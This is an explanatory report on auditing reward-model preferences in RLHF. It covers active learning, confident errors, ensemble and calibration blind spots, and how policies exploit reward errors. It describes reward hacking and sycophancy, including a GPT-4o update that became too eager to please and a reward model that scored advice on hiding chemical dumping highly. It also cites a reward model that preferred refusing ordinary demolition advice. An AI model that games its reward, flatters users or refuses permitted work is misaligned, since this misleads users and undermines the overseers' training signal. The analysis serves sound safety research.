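# Auditing the preferences a reward model is already sure of

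## Reward models, active learning and the pairs left unchecked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers fit a *reward model* to predict these judgements, then use its scores to train the AI system, called the *policy*. Human judgements are expensive, and *active learning* reduces the number needed by using the current reward model to choose which comparisons people label next, usually those it predicts with the least confidence. People then rarely label the comparisons it predicts with high confidence. A *residual audit* is a small, continuing human check on those confident predictions to find or measure the errors among them.

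### From a label to a score

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or a model judges better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The user preferred the second answer.

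Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes labellers marking their preference on a scale, for instance five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. Before training, even an eight-point rating is usually reduced to a single bit that records which response won. The winning response was only better than the one alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

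To build a reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a small component, a "head", that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Call the two numbers in a pair r(A) and r(B). Their difference, m = r(A) − r(B), is the margin. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, turns the margin into a probability:

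P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

A margin of 0 gives an even chance that a person prefers A. A margin of 1 gives a 73% chance, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 4 gives 98%. Negative margins mirror these, so −2 gives a 12% chance. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

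Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser). If a pair has a margin of 4 and the label agrees with the model, the pair's loss is about 0.02 and it barely changes the parameters. If the label contradicts the model, the loss is about 4.02 and the pair has a large effect on them.

Developers then use the scores to train the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, PPO, which limits the size of each update) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, because a policy trained only to raise its score can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. No person judges the individual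 responses at this stage, and the policy learns to produce more of the kinds of response that the reward model overrates.

### One round of active learning

Human labels tend to arrive in batches. Lambert describes vendors delivering them weekly over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. Active learning fits this rhythm, and a round goes like this:

1. Fit the reward model to all the labels so far.
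2. Score every unlabelled pair in the pool and compute how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Send the least certain pairs to people, as many as the budget allows.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and refit.

Active learning favours uncertain pairs partly because their labels carry more information. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Liu and colleagues show that the Fisher information in one label (a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down the parameters) is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response wins. This factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. All else equal, about fourteen labels on pairs where one response has a 98% chance of winning provide as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair. In practice, p has to be estimated by the model, whose confidence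 can be mistaken.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that updates the reward model and the policy continually as labels come in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. However, the labels came from a simulator built on a larger reward model, and part of the gain came from the continual updating rather than the choice of pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods on crowd-sourced human labels and found none that did better when choosing pairs actively than when choosing them at random.

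### What counts as uncertain

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the difference between the scores one model gives the two responses. People then label the pairs with the smallest differences. This method needs nothing beyond the model itself, but it cannot distinguish pairs that people disagree about from pairs the model has had too little data to judge.

Disagreement within an ensemble helps estimate that difference. Developers train several reward models, or several heads on one shared language model, which takes less compute, and measure how much their predictions vary. Asghari and colleagues used 100 such heads. For each prompt, the policy generated sixteen responses, and the system sent for labeling the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across the heads.

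Choosing pairs by small margin and choosing them by disagreement can give different results. Suppose three heads give one pair margins of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and a second pair margins of 3, 2 and −2. A small-margin rule picks the first pair, because its average margin is 0 and the second pair's is 1. A disagreement rule picks the second pair. All three heads already predict that people would split almost evenly on the first pair, so another label may only confirm this, whereas a label on the second pair is evidence about which heads are wrong. Both signals are useful. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which deals with models that score single steps of reasoning, found that a single model's uncertainty and an ensemble's disagreement complement each other.

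A third measure is the width of a confidence interval, the range of margins that are plausible given the labels so far. The interval is wide when few labelled pairs differ in the same ways as the pair in question. A rule that picks the pair with the widest interval therefore favours pairs with little relevant data, whether or not the winner is in doubt.

Developers can also build intervals from an ensemble by taking its average score plus or minus some multiple of the spread. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, uses such intervals to compare the uncertainty estimates of ensembles and Bayesian methods. It counts a prediction as confident when the intervals around the two responses' scores do not overlap, and it reports a "confident false" rate, the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and wrong. No method was best across model sizes and datasets. So two teams with the same data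 but different uncertainty measures could easily have reward models that are confident about different pairs.

### A rule that passes over settled pairs

In Zhao and Jun's (2026) account of active selection, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the reward model's only task is to get the sign of every margin right, meaning which response wins. For this task, where an interval lies matters more than how wide it is.

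In an invented example, pair W has an estimated margin of 3 and an interval from 1 to 5, while pair N has an estimated margin of 0.2 and an interval from −0.4 to 0.8. A rule based on interval width sends W to people, because its interval is more than three times as wide. But every plausible margin for W is positive, so its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule instead sends N, whose winner is still uncertain.

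Their score is the amount by which an interval's half-width must still shrink before the interval excludes zero, which is the half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated margin. For N that is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. For W it is 2 − 3 = −1. Any pair whose interval lies wholly on one side of zero gets a negative score and ranks below every pair with a positive one. The pair is not permanently excluded, since the intervals change at each refit and its interval may include zero again. Until the pair is selected, though, only labels on *other* pairs can cause that change.

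Zhao and Jun prove how many labels this can save in a constructed case with d pairs, each of which depends on a separate parameter. The last pair has a small true margin ε, and the others have a true margin of 1. A width-based rule labels all the pairs about evenly until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

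They also tested the rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing 50 pairs at a time. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. In a separate test of their more elaborate algorithm on artificial data, the small-margin rule used its labels on 40 hard pairs that all resembled one another. It left many of the 60 easy pairs with wide intervals, so a large estimated margin can have very little evidence behind it.

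Ignoring settled pairs is sensible if the method's assumptions hold:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, bounded features, so some setting of the parameters gets every preference right.
- People's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for that one reward.
- No pair is an exact tie.
- The choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. The formula for the intervals needs this, and active selection breaks it by design. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm repairs the breach by having people label the selected pairs afresh at the end. Their simple greedy rule, the one described above, does not.

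Under these conditions, an interval that excludes zero has the right sign with a probability the developer chooses in advance, such as 95%. All pairs share the same parameters, so a label on one pair is also evidence about others with overlapping features, including settled pairs that nobody checks. A reward model in production meets these conditions approximately at best, because its features shift during training and its labellers disagree with each other.

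An active pipeline can also favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality instead of near-ties. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a pool of 30 language models supplies candidate responses to each prompt, and an ensemble predicts their rewards with upper and lower bounds. A selection rule then picks two responses to each prompt, rather than choosing among prompts, another language model labels the pair as judge, and the reward model is retrained. The two best rules favoured large-gap pairs and gave comparable or better results with as little as a sixth of the data. Two established rules that tend to pair one strong answer with another did worse than random choice. Under a large-gap rule, the neglected pairs would be those of similar quality, so a team planning an audit first has to find out which pairs its own selection rule leaves out.

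### The running example

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a team has a pool of 1,000,000 preference pairs and can pay for 10,000 human labels in each training round. The team uses a common kind of selection rule that favours uncertain pairs. The *confident region* is the 900,000 pairs whose predicted preference the system accepts without a human label. The *boundary region* is the other 100,000 pairs, which the model is unsure of and from which active learning selects pairs for humans to label.

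| | Confident region | Boundary region |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Pairs the model gets wrong | 900 | 35,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 35% |
| Errors expected in 10,000 random labels | 10 | 3,500 |

A *confident error* is a pair in the confident region for which the model scores the wrong response higher. Of the 900 confident errors, 45 are *critical errors*, which lead to a safety failure rather than just a worse answer. For example, the model might score a fluent reply with a dangerous drug dose well above a plainer one with the safe dose. One in 20,000 pairs in the confident region is a critical error.

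If all errors were equally bad, these numbers would seem to favor active learning. A label in the boundary region is 350 times as likely to expose an error as one in the confident region, which holds nine tenths of the pairs but only 2.5% of the errors. However, the 45 critical errors are worse than the rest, and a real team would not have these figures. If the team labels only pairs in the boundary region, it has no direct evidence on whether the confident region contains 900 errors or 9,000.

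The team's labels are a poor guide because active selection changes the mix of comparisons that people see. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how the biases of language models acting as judges can cancel out across a reference pool but not across the selected pairs. In the running example, the model is wrong on 35% of the pairs the team labelled and 3.6% of the whole pool, and neither figure measures the 0.1%.

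A residual audit sets aside some of each round's labels for the confident region. It can estimate the error rate there and still miss the critical errors. If the team spent an entire round's 10,000 labels on random confident pairs, it would get a fair estimate of the overall error rate but would find only 0.5 critical errors on average.

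## How confident errors arise and stay hidden

A confident error can last because the rule that chooses which pairs people label relies on the same wrong predictions. Some researchers call such errors "unknown unknowns" and pay people to hunt for them. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta shows how they arise, using the example of a learner that has to choose only one number but never finds the best value, however many labels it gets.

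### Four groups on a line

The data are points on a line, and each has a hidden label, plus or minus. They fall into four groups, from left to right:

| Group | Share of the points | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | minus |
| 2 | 5% | plus |
| 3 | 5% | minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | plus |

The learner picks a threshold and predicts minus for every point to its left and plus for the rest. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2 and is wrong only on the left half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

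The learner starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly queries the label of the point nearest its current threshold. Groups 1 and 4 hold 90% of the points, so a small first sample may come entirely from them. The learner then puts its threshold near the middle of the line, which is inside group 3. The nearest unlabelled point is also in group 3, and so is the next one. Each label helps locate the place in group 3 where minus turns to plus, and the threshold settles there. It misclassifies all of group 2, an error of 5%, which is twice the lowest possible error. More labels don't help, because they all come from group 3.

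Nothing in the labels reveals the problem. The final threshold agrees with every label the learner has received, while the better threshold contradicts all the minus labels from group 3. A team that checked the learner against those labels would measure 100% accuracy and reject the better threshold.

The first random sample is the only chance to notice group 2. Each random label misses it with probability 0.95, so n labels all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 labels, 21% for 30 and 5% for 60. A modest random start therefore protects against overlooking a group this size, but not a much smaller one. In the running example, if the 45 critical errors were the only pairs of their kind in the pool and the team drew its first 10,000 labels at random from the whole pool, each error would have a 1% chance of selection. The sample would miss all 45 with probability 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%.

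A selection rule can leave a reward model's confident errors uncorrected because of how it values labels. The p(1 − p) measure of a label's information averages over the two possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. At a margin of 4, the model gives a 98% chance to the label that agrees with it, which would change it little, and a 2% chance to the label that contradicts it, which would change it a lot. If the model is wrong about this kind of pair, nearly every label will contradict it. Weighting by the actual label probabilities then gives about 0.96, almost four times the 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. The rule can therefore rank the most useful labels last, because it calculates their value from the model's mistaken probabilities.

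### Keeping every plausible classifier

A learner can avoid the trap by considering every threshold that fits the labels so far, rather than committing to one. Dasgupta describes an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that keeps every classifier consistent with the labels and requests a new label whenever any of them disagree about a point. After a first sample from groups 1 and 4, every threshold between those groups still fits the labels. Some of them put group 2 on the plus side and some on the minus side, so the learner requests a label from that group.

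This version works only if some classifier is perfect, because otherwise the labels eventually rule out every candidate. A later algorithm, DHM, keeps every classifier whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. When all the remaining classifiers agree about a point, DHM gives it the agreed label without requesting one and adds it to the training data, so the data keep the same mix of points as the population. Some of these assigned labels are wrong, but each wrong label shifts the measured error of every remaining classifier by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

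The set of plausible classifiers is, in Dasgupta's words, "unmanageably large in most cases of interest". A learner can avoid listing them by training twice for each point, once with each possible label, and asking a person for the label only if both remain plausible. For a reward model and a pool of one million pairs, that would mean up to two million training runs. Large neural networks are also flexible enough to fit either label on almost any single pair, so a person would still have to label nearly every pair.

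Zhao and Jun's confidence intervals serve a similar purpose with a reasonable amount of computation, since they cover all the plausible parameter settings, but they work only if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers of large reward models generally use one model or a small ensemble and accept that its confidence may be misplaced.

### How often confident reward models are wrong

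*RewardUQ* defines the confident-false rate as a share of all pairs, not just the confident ones. In the running example it is 900 out of 1,000,000, or 0.09%. An audit of the confident region needs the error rate inside that region, which is 900 out of 900,000, or 0.1%. The two rates are close here because the region covers 90% of the pairs, but they can be far apart. A model that is confident on a tenth of the pairs and wrong on a fifth of those has a confident-false rate of 2% but an error rate of 20% inside the confident region.

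*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, using models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the public test set RewardBench. As models grew, the share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident, wrong ones fell. Overall scores improved less and less with size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

Starting from models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs also gave a better balance between confident correct predictions and confident errors than starting from general-purpose language models. The benefit was largest for an ensemble of small heads and a single head with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty, the two methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged. The single head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but the ensemble beat it on one of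 the three training datasets.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measured error rates on both sides of a confidence threshold. Their reward model is a language model with 14 billion parameters that reads two responses and answers A or B. Its confidence is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If this is at least 5, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the model writes a short review of the responses and answers again. A confidence of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, or a probability of 99.3%, so fewer than one in a hundred confident answers should be wrong. The actual rates were much higher on all three test sets. The last column follows from the other three:

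| Test set | Pairs on which the model is confident | Wrong when confident | Wrong when unsure | Share of all errors that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general) | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 25% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 32% |
| JudgeBench (hard questions with objective answers) | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 21% |

Changing the threshold changes which errors count as confident, but at this one, between a fifth and a third of all errors were among the judgments the system accepts without review. Zhu and colleagues also had the model review its confident errors to see whether a second look would have helped. It corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench, 385 of 877 on RM-Bench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench.

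A stronger model can review the uncertain pairs instead. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 6,800 preference pairs and gave each new pair an uncertainty score that rises with its distance from the training data. Their system sends pairs that score above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model that reasons before it answers, and keeps the smaller model's prediction for the rest. When they divided the test pairs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose.

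On RM-Bench, the smaller model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the least certain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, and sending every pair raised it to 88.1%. The last 6.2 points came entirely from pairs that the smaller model was relatively sure of. The gap between sending some pairs and sending all of them was 12.2 points in mathematics and 9.5 in code, but in safety, sending only some did slightly better. On RewardBench, the overall gap was only 0.7 points. Confident errors were common in some subjects and perhaps rare in others, though this comparison shows only those that DeepSeek-R1 could correct.

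A well-calibrated model, whose stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, can still make many confident errors. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions to chatbot answers. On the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, the models were right on 77% or 78% of pairs, depending on their size. Accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the predictions with the widest score gaps, so 13% of these more confident predictions were still wrong. Yet the average difference between confidence and accuracy was under 3%.

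Calibration tests group predictions by confidence and compare averages, so they can't detect errors that cluster in one kind of pair. If the model in the running example assigned 99.9% confidence to all 900,000 confident pairs, it would be perfectly calibrated even if all 45 critical errors concerned drug doses.

### Biases that affect many pairs at once

Errors cluster when a reward model responds to something other than quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, and found several such biases in all five:

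- **Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Hedging.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers and could choose a short wrong one over a long correct one.
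- **Position.** Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on where in the list the correct answer stood, with deviations of 2% to 28%.
- **Writing style.** Rewards were weakly correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

These tests recorded which response won but not by how much, so they don't show how many errors were confident. But a bias can easily produce confident errors. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score 1 point higher than a wrong one, and the model adds 4 points to any answer that agrees with the user. If only the wrong answer agrees, it wins by 3 points, and the model gives it a 95% chance of being the one people prefer.

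Active learning can sometimes correct this without an audit. If the correct answer should win by 4 points, the same bias cancels its lead and the pair lands in the boundary region. People then pick the correct answer, and training on that label reduces the reward the model gives for agreement. This works only if enough pairs affected by the bias fall near a margin of 0. If the bias appears only on a rare kind of prompt, or is always large enough to decide the outcome, the boundary region may contain no such pairs. The affected pairs are then in the same position as group 2 on Dasgupta's line.

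Some biases are hard to remove even after they are found. Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and position biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. The same method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only errors that its members don't share. In one design that *RewardUQ* tests, 20 small heads use the same internal representation from one language model and train on the same preference pairs. The heads differ mainly in their random starting weights, and a training penalty keeps each head near its own starting point to preserve some variety. On prompts unlike any in the training data, the labels constrain the heads very little, so the heads tend to disagree,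 which the system registers as uncertainty.

On familiar-looking prompts, the labels constrain the heads much more. If agreeable answers won most of the training comparisons, every head can learn to reward agreement. Suppose three heads prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one by margins of 3, 2.5 and 2. The average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer still wins at two standard deviations below the average. A rule based on disagreement would pass over this pair. In the same way, if training puts several thresholds on Dasgupta's line all in group 3, they all give the same wrong answer about group 2.

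Fein and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Their five models came from three developers and several different base models, but all five were biased towards agreeing with the user. Heads that share both a base model and training data have more in common than these models do. However, Fein and colleagues did not test an ensemble, and models with the same bias may still go wrong on different questions.

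### Wrong labels

Corrupted labels can also produce confident errors. One wrong label among many similar pairs with correct labels usually does little harm, because the correct ones outweigh it. But if labellers make the same mistake on a whole category of pairs, the model learns the mistake and becomes more confident in it with each such label. An uncertainty score based on distance from the training data, like the one Xu and colleagues use, wouldn't flag these pairs, because the training data contain many like them.

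A small number of wrong labels can teach a reward model the wrong rule. Peng and colleagues took users' complaints as a sign of a bad response, but some users had complained because the chatbot rightly refused a dangerous or otherwise sensitive request. A correction step fixed about 572 of these labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%. On test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller of their two models preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts, where answering was right, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Peng and colleagues give accuracy rather than confidence for the refusal pairs, but 28.5% is so far below the 50% expected from guessing that the uncorrected model must have learned the wrong rule, not merely been unsure.

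### How much is wrong, and how badly

Confidence tracks accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that unsure answers were wrong about two to six times as often as confident ones, and that accuracy also rose with confidence in six other language models. Xu and colleagues compared choosing which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1 by uncertainty with choosing the same number at random. At the 44% setting on RM-Bench, accuracy was 81.9% when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 77.1% when they were chosen at random. Confident predictions are mostly right, so a team has good reason to use most of its labels in the boundary region.

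The benchmark error rates are probably also higher than in an ordinary pool, since test designers often choose difficult or misleading pairs. Still, the running example's 0.1% is an optimistic assumption. At the 3.0% that Zhu and colleagues measured on RewardBench, the confident region would contain 27,000 errors instead of 900.

An error rate says nothing about how serious the errors are. Zhu and colleagues describe three confident errors in detail:

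- A user asked for dishes to make with dough and cheese. The model preferred a broad list of ideas to a set of usable recipes, which is arguably a matter of taste.
- A property owner asked how best to destroy an old building. The model preferred a refusal to sensible advice about permits, asbestos and hiring professionals.
- In a chemistry problem, both responses derived the same equation, and the model chose the one that got the final step wrong. This was the most confident of the three errors, with odds of about 1,800 to 1.

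Each counts as one error, although a wrong number in a chemistry calculation could do far more harm than a vague list of dishes.

Developers sometimes protect the policy from a faulty reward model by lowering the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain, or by leaving those responses out of training. *RewardUQ* lists several such methods. These methods do nothing about confident errors and can make them more influential. A wrong response with a high score and low uncertainty keeps its full reward, while the uncertain responses competing with it lose some of theirs.

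## Deciding what the audit must show and which pairs it covers

A residual audit can measure the error rate of the confident region, show that critical errors there are rare, or find a kind of prompt on which the model is nearly always wrong. These goals need different samples, so a team should choose among them before it buys any labels. It also has to decide which pairs to draw from and how many failures it can accept.

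### Three goals

Number the pairs in the confident region from 1 to N. Let eᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the wrong response in pair i and 0 otherwise. Let wᵢ be a severity weight, which the team sets according to how much harm that error would do. The average error of the region is

L = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / N, with the sum running over all N pairs.

If every weight is 1, L is the ordinary error rate, which is 0.1% in the running example. The average over a simple random sample is an unbiased estimate of that rate.

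For critical errors, let cᵢ be 1 if an error on pair i would cause a safety failure and 0 otherwise. The critical error rate is

q = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ) / N,

which is 45 out of 900,000, or 0.005%. An estimate of q is little use here, because a sample with no critical errors gives an estimate of zero. The team needs an upper limit U, calculated from the labels, that is at least as large as q with probability 1 − α, where α is the risk of being wrong that the team accepts. The region passes if U is no higher than a tolerated rate, q_max.

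It is safer for a team to give critical errors their own limit than to cover both goals with one weighted average, which can hide a rise in critical errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on undetected failures in AI evaluation, gives critical failures a weight of 3, high-severity ones 2, medium ones 1 and low ones 0.5, and caps the weighted total per 1,000 requests. Suppose the team gives its 45 critical errors a weight of 3 and the other 855 a weight of 1, for a total of 990. If the next reward model makes 90 critical errors and 720 others, critical errors have doubled but the total is still 990. A weight of 100 would expose the change, but the estimate would then vary widely with whether the sample happened to include a critical error.

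Equally accurate models can also differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 open-weight language models to 10,000 questions for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Differences in error rate left 64.5% of the variation in Wang's severity measure unexplained. These models were answering questions rather than judging responses, but reward models could easily differ in the same way.

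The third goal is to find a group of pairs that the model gets wrong. Suppose all 45 critical errors come from 60 pairs about a drug whose safe dose is lower for children. The model is wrong on 75% of this group, yet the group adds only 0.005 percentage points to the region's error rate. A few examples might be enough for someone to recognise the pattern, and the team can look wherever it suspects errors. But it can't use the pairs it finds this way to estimate L or q unless it knows the chance each pair had of being drawn.

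All three goals depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 90 shared prompts, with 9,000 responses from each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14%, so which model looks worse depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. In a preference pair, both responses may be unsafe. The reward model can then correctly choose the better one and still reward an unsafe answer, so labellers should also record whether the response it prefers is safe.

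### Pool pairs or policy outputs

The 900,000 confident pairs come from the original labelling pool, but during policy training the reward model scores whatever the current policy writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy measured on other prompts and responses can therefore be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a model's accuracy on the comparison data and on the trained policy's outputs.

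Sampling from the pool tests whether the model's preferences are accurate enough to accept without a human label, while sampling policy outputs tests whether the policy is learning harmful behavior from the reward. The results can differ greatly, because a response that is rare in the pool may become common after training.

*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a response with this potential. A user asked how to dispose of toxic chemicals without being noticed, and the response explained how to hide the evidence. The reward model was trained on no examples about environmental damage, and it gave the response a high score. The starting policy was relatively unlikely to produce this response, so a pool of that policy's responses would contain few like it. Training against this reward model would make such responses more likely.

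### How a rare error spreads

Each training step makes responses with above-average scores more likely. An overrated response scores above average, so the policy's next batch contains more responses like it, which the reward model also overrates. This continues until training stops or the penalty for moving away from the starting policy outweighs the gain in score.

Suppose the starting policy recommends a dangerous dose in one response out of 2,000. If the team pairs responses at random, about 0.1% of pairs contain one dangerous response and one sound one. In those pairs, the reward model scores the dangerous response 4 points higher. It gives the sound responses nearly equal scores but ranks every other pair correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

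The usual penalty is a weight τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The policy that does best under this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this kind of exponential reweighting in their proofs. In the example, it multiplies the odds of a dangerous response by exp(4/τ):

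| Penalty weight τ | Dangerous responses | Wrong pairs, both responses from the trained policy | Wrong pairs, one response from each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.37% | 0.73% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 99.98% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

At a weight of 0.5, the 0.1% of pairs that the model gets wrong determine what the policy learns. The other 99.9% have little effect because their margins are so small. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas training also depends on the size of the margin.

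In the bottom row, nearly every response from the trained policy is dangerous, so two of them rarely differ in safety and the reward model makes almost no ranking errors on such pairs. An audit of those pairs alone would misleadingly report a lower error rate than before training. If the team instead pairs each new response with one from the starting policy, it will find that the reward model ranks almost every pair incorrectly.

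These figures are for the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the scores of the policy's likely responses vary little, and a flaw in one response out of 2,000 adds little variation at first. Selecting among finished responses can have a similar effect without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. With the same starting policy, it returns a dangerous response 4.9% of the time when N is 100 and 39% when N is 1,000, because a dangerous response scores highest whenever one is generated. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N at first and then fell.

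OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply, as in responses with it. An audit of policy outputs should therefore include prompts outside the category the reward was designed for.

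The audit should also use the complete reward that training uses. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. An audit of the main reward model alone could have missed the problem too.

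### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy. If the training data give every possible action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be extremely low when the data barely cover some actions. For any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens when some bad policy mostly takes actions that the data hardly cover, because the reward model can overrate those actions without raising its average error much. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a starting policy.

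Huang and colleagues give a lower bound on the worst-case loss for a single prompt. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. Let C be the average, over a better policy's responses, of how many times more likely that policy is to write them than the starting policy is. C is higher when the starting policy covers the better one poorly. For any method of choosing responses and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). With a mean squared error of 0.001 and C = 250, that is 0.125 points of true reward. Many reward models with the same error would do less damage, but an audit that measures only average error can't distinguish them from the worst case.

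### When staying near the starting policy helps

In the dose example, dangerous responses remain a minority as long as their lead divided by τ is below about 7.6, the natural logarithm of 2,000. Rarity gives weak protection, since making the dangerous response ten times rarer raises that limit by only 2.3. A heavier penalty protects more, but it also holds back good responses with the same lead.

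Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is unrelated to quality, both have light tails (extreme values are exponentially rare), and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalty can fail completely. A policy can raise its average reward by occasionally writing a response with an enormous undeserved score, but do this so rarely that its KL divergence from the starting policy stays near zero. Its responses are then hardly better on average than the starting policy's.

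Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores mostly seemed to be light-tailed, which is encouraging. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have errors at all. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors. A bias towards flattery or hedging could create the same kind of dependence.

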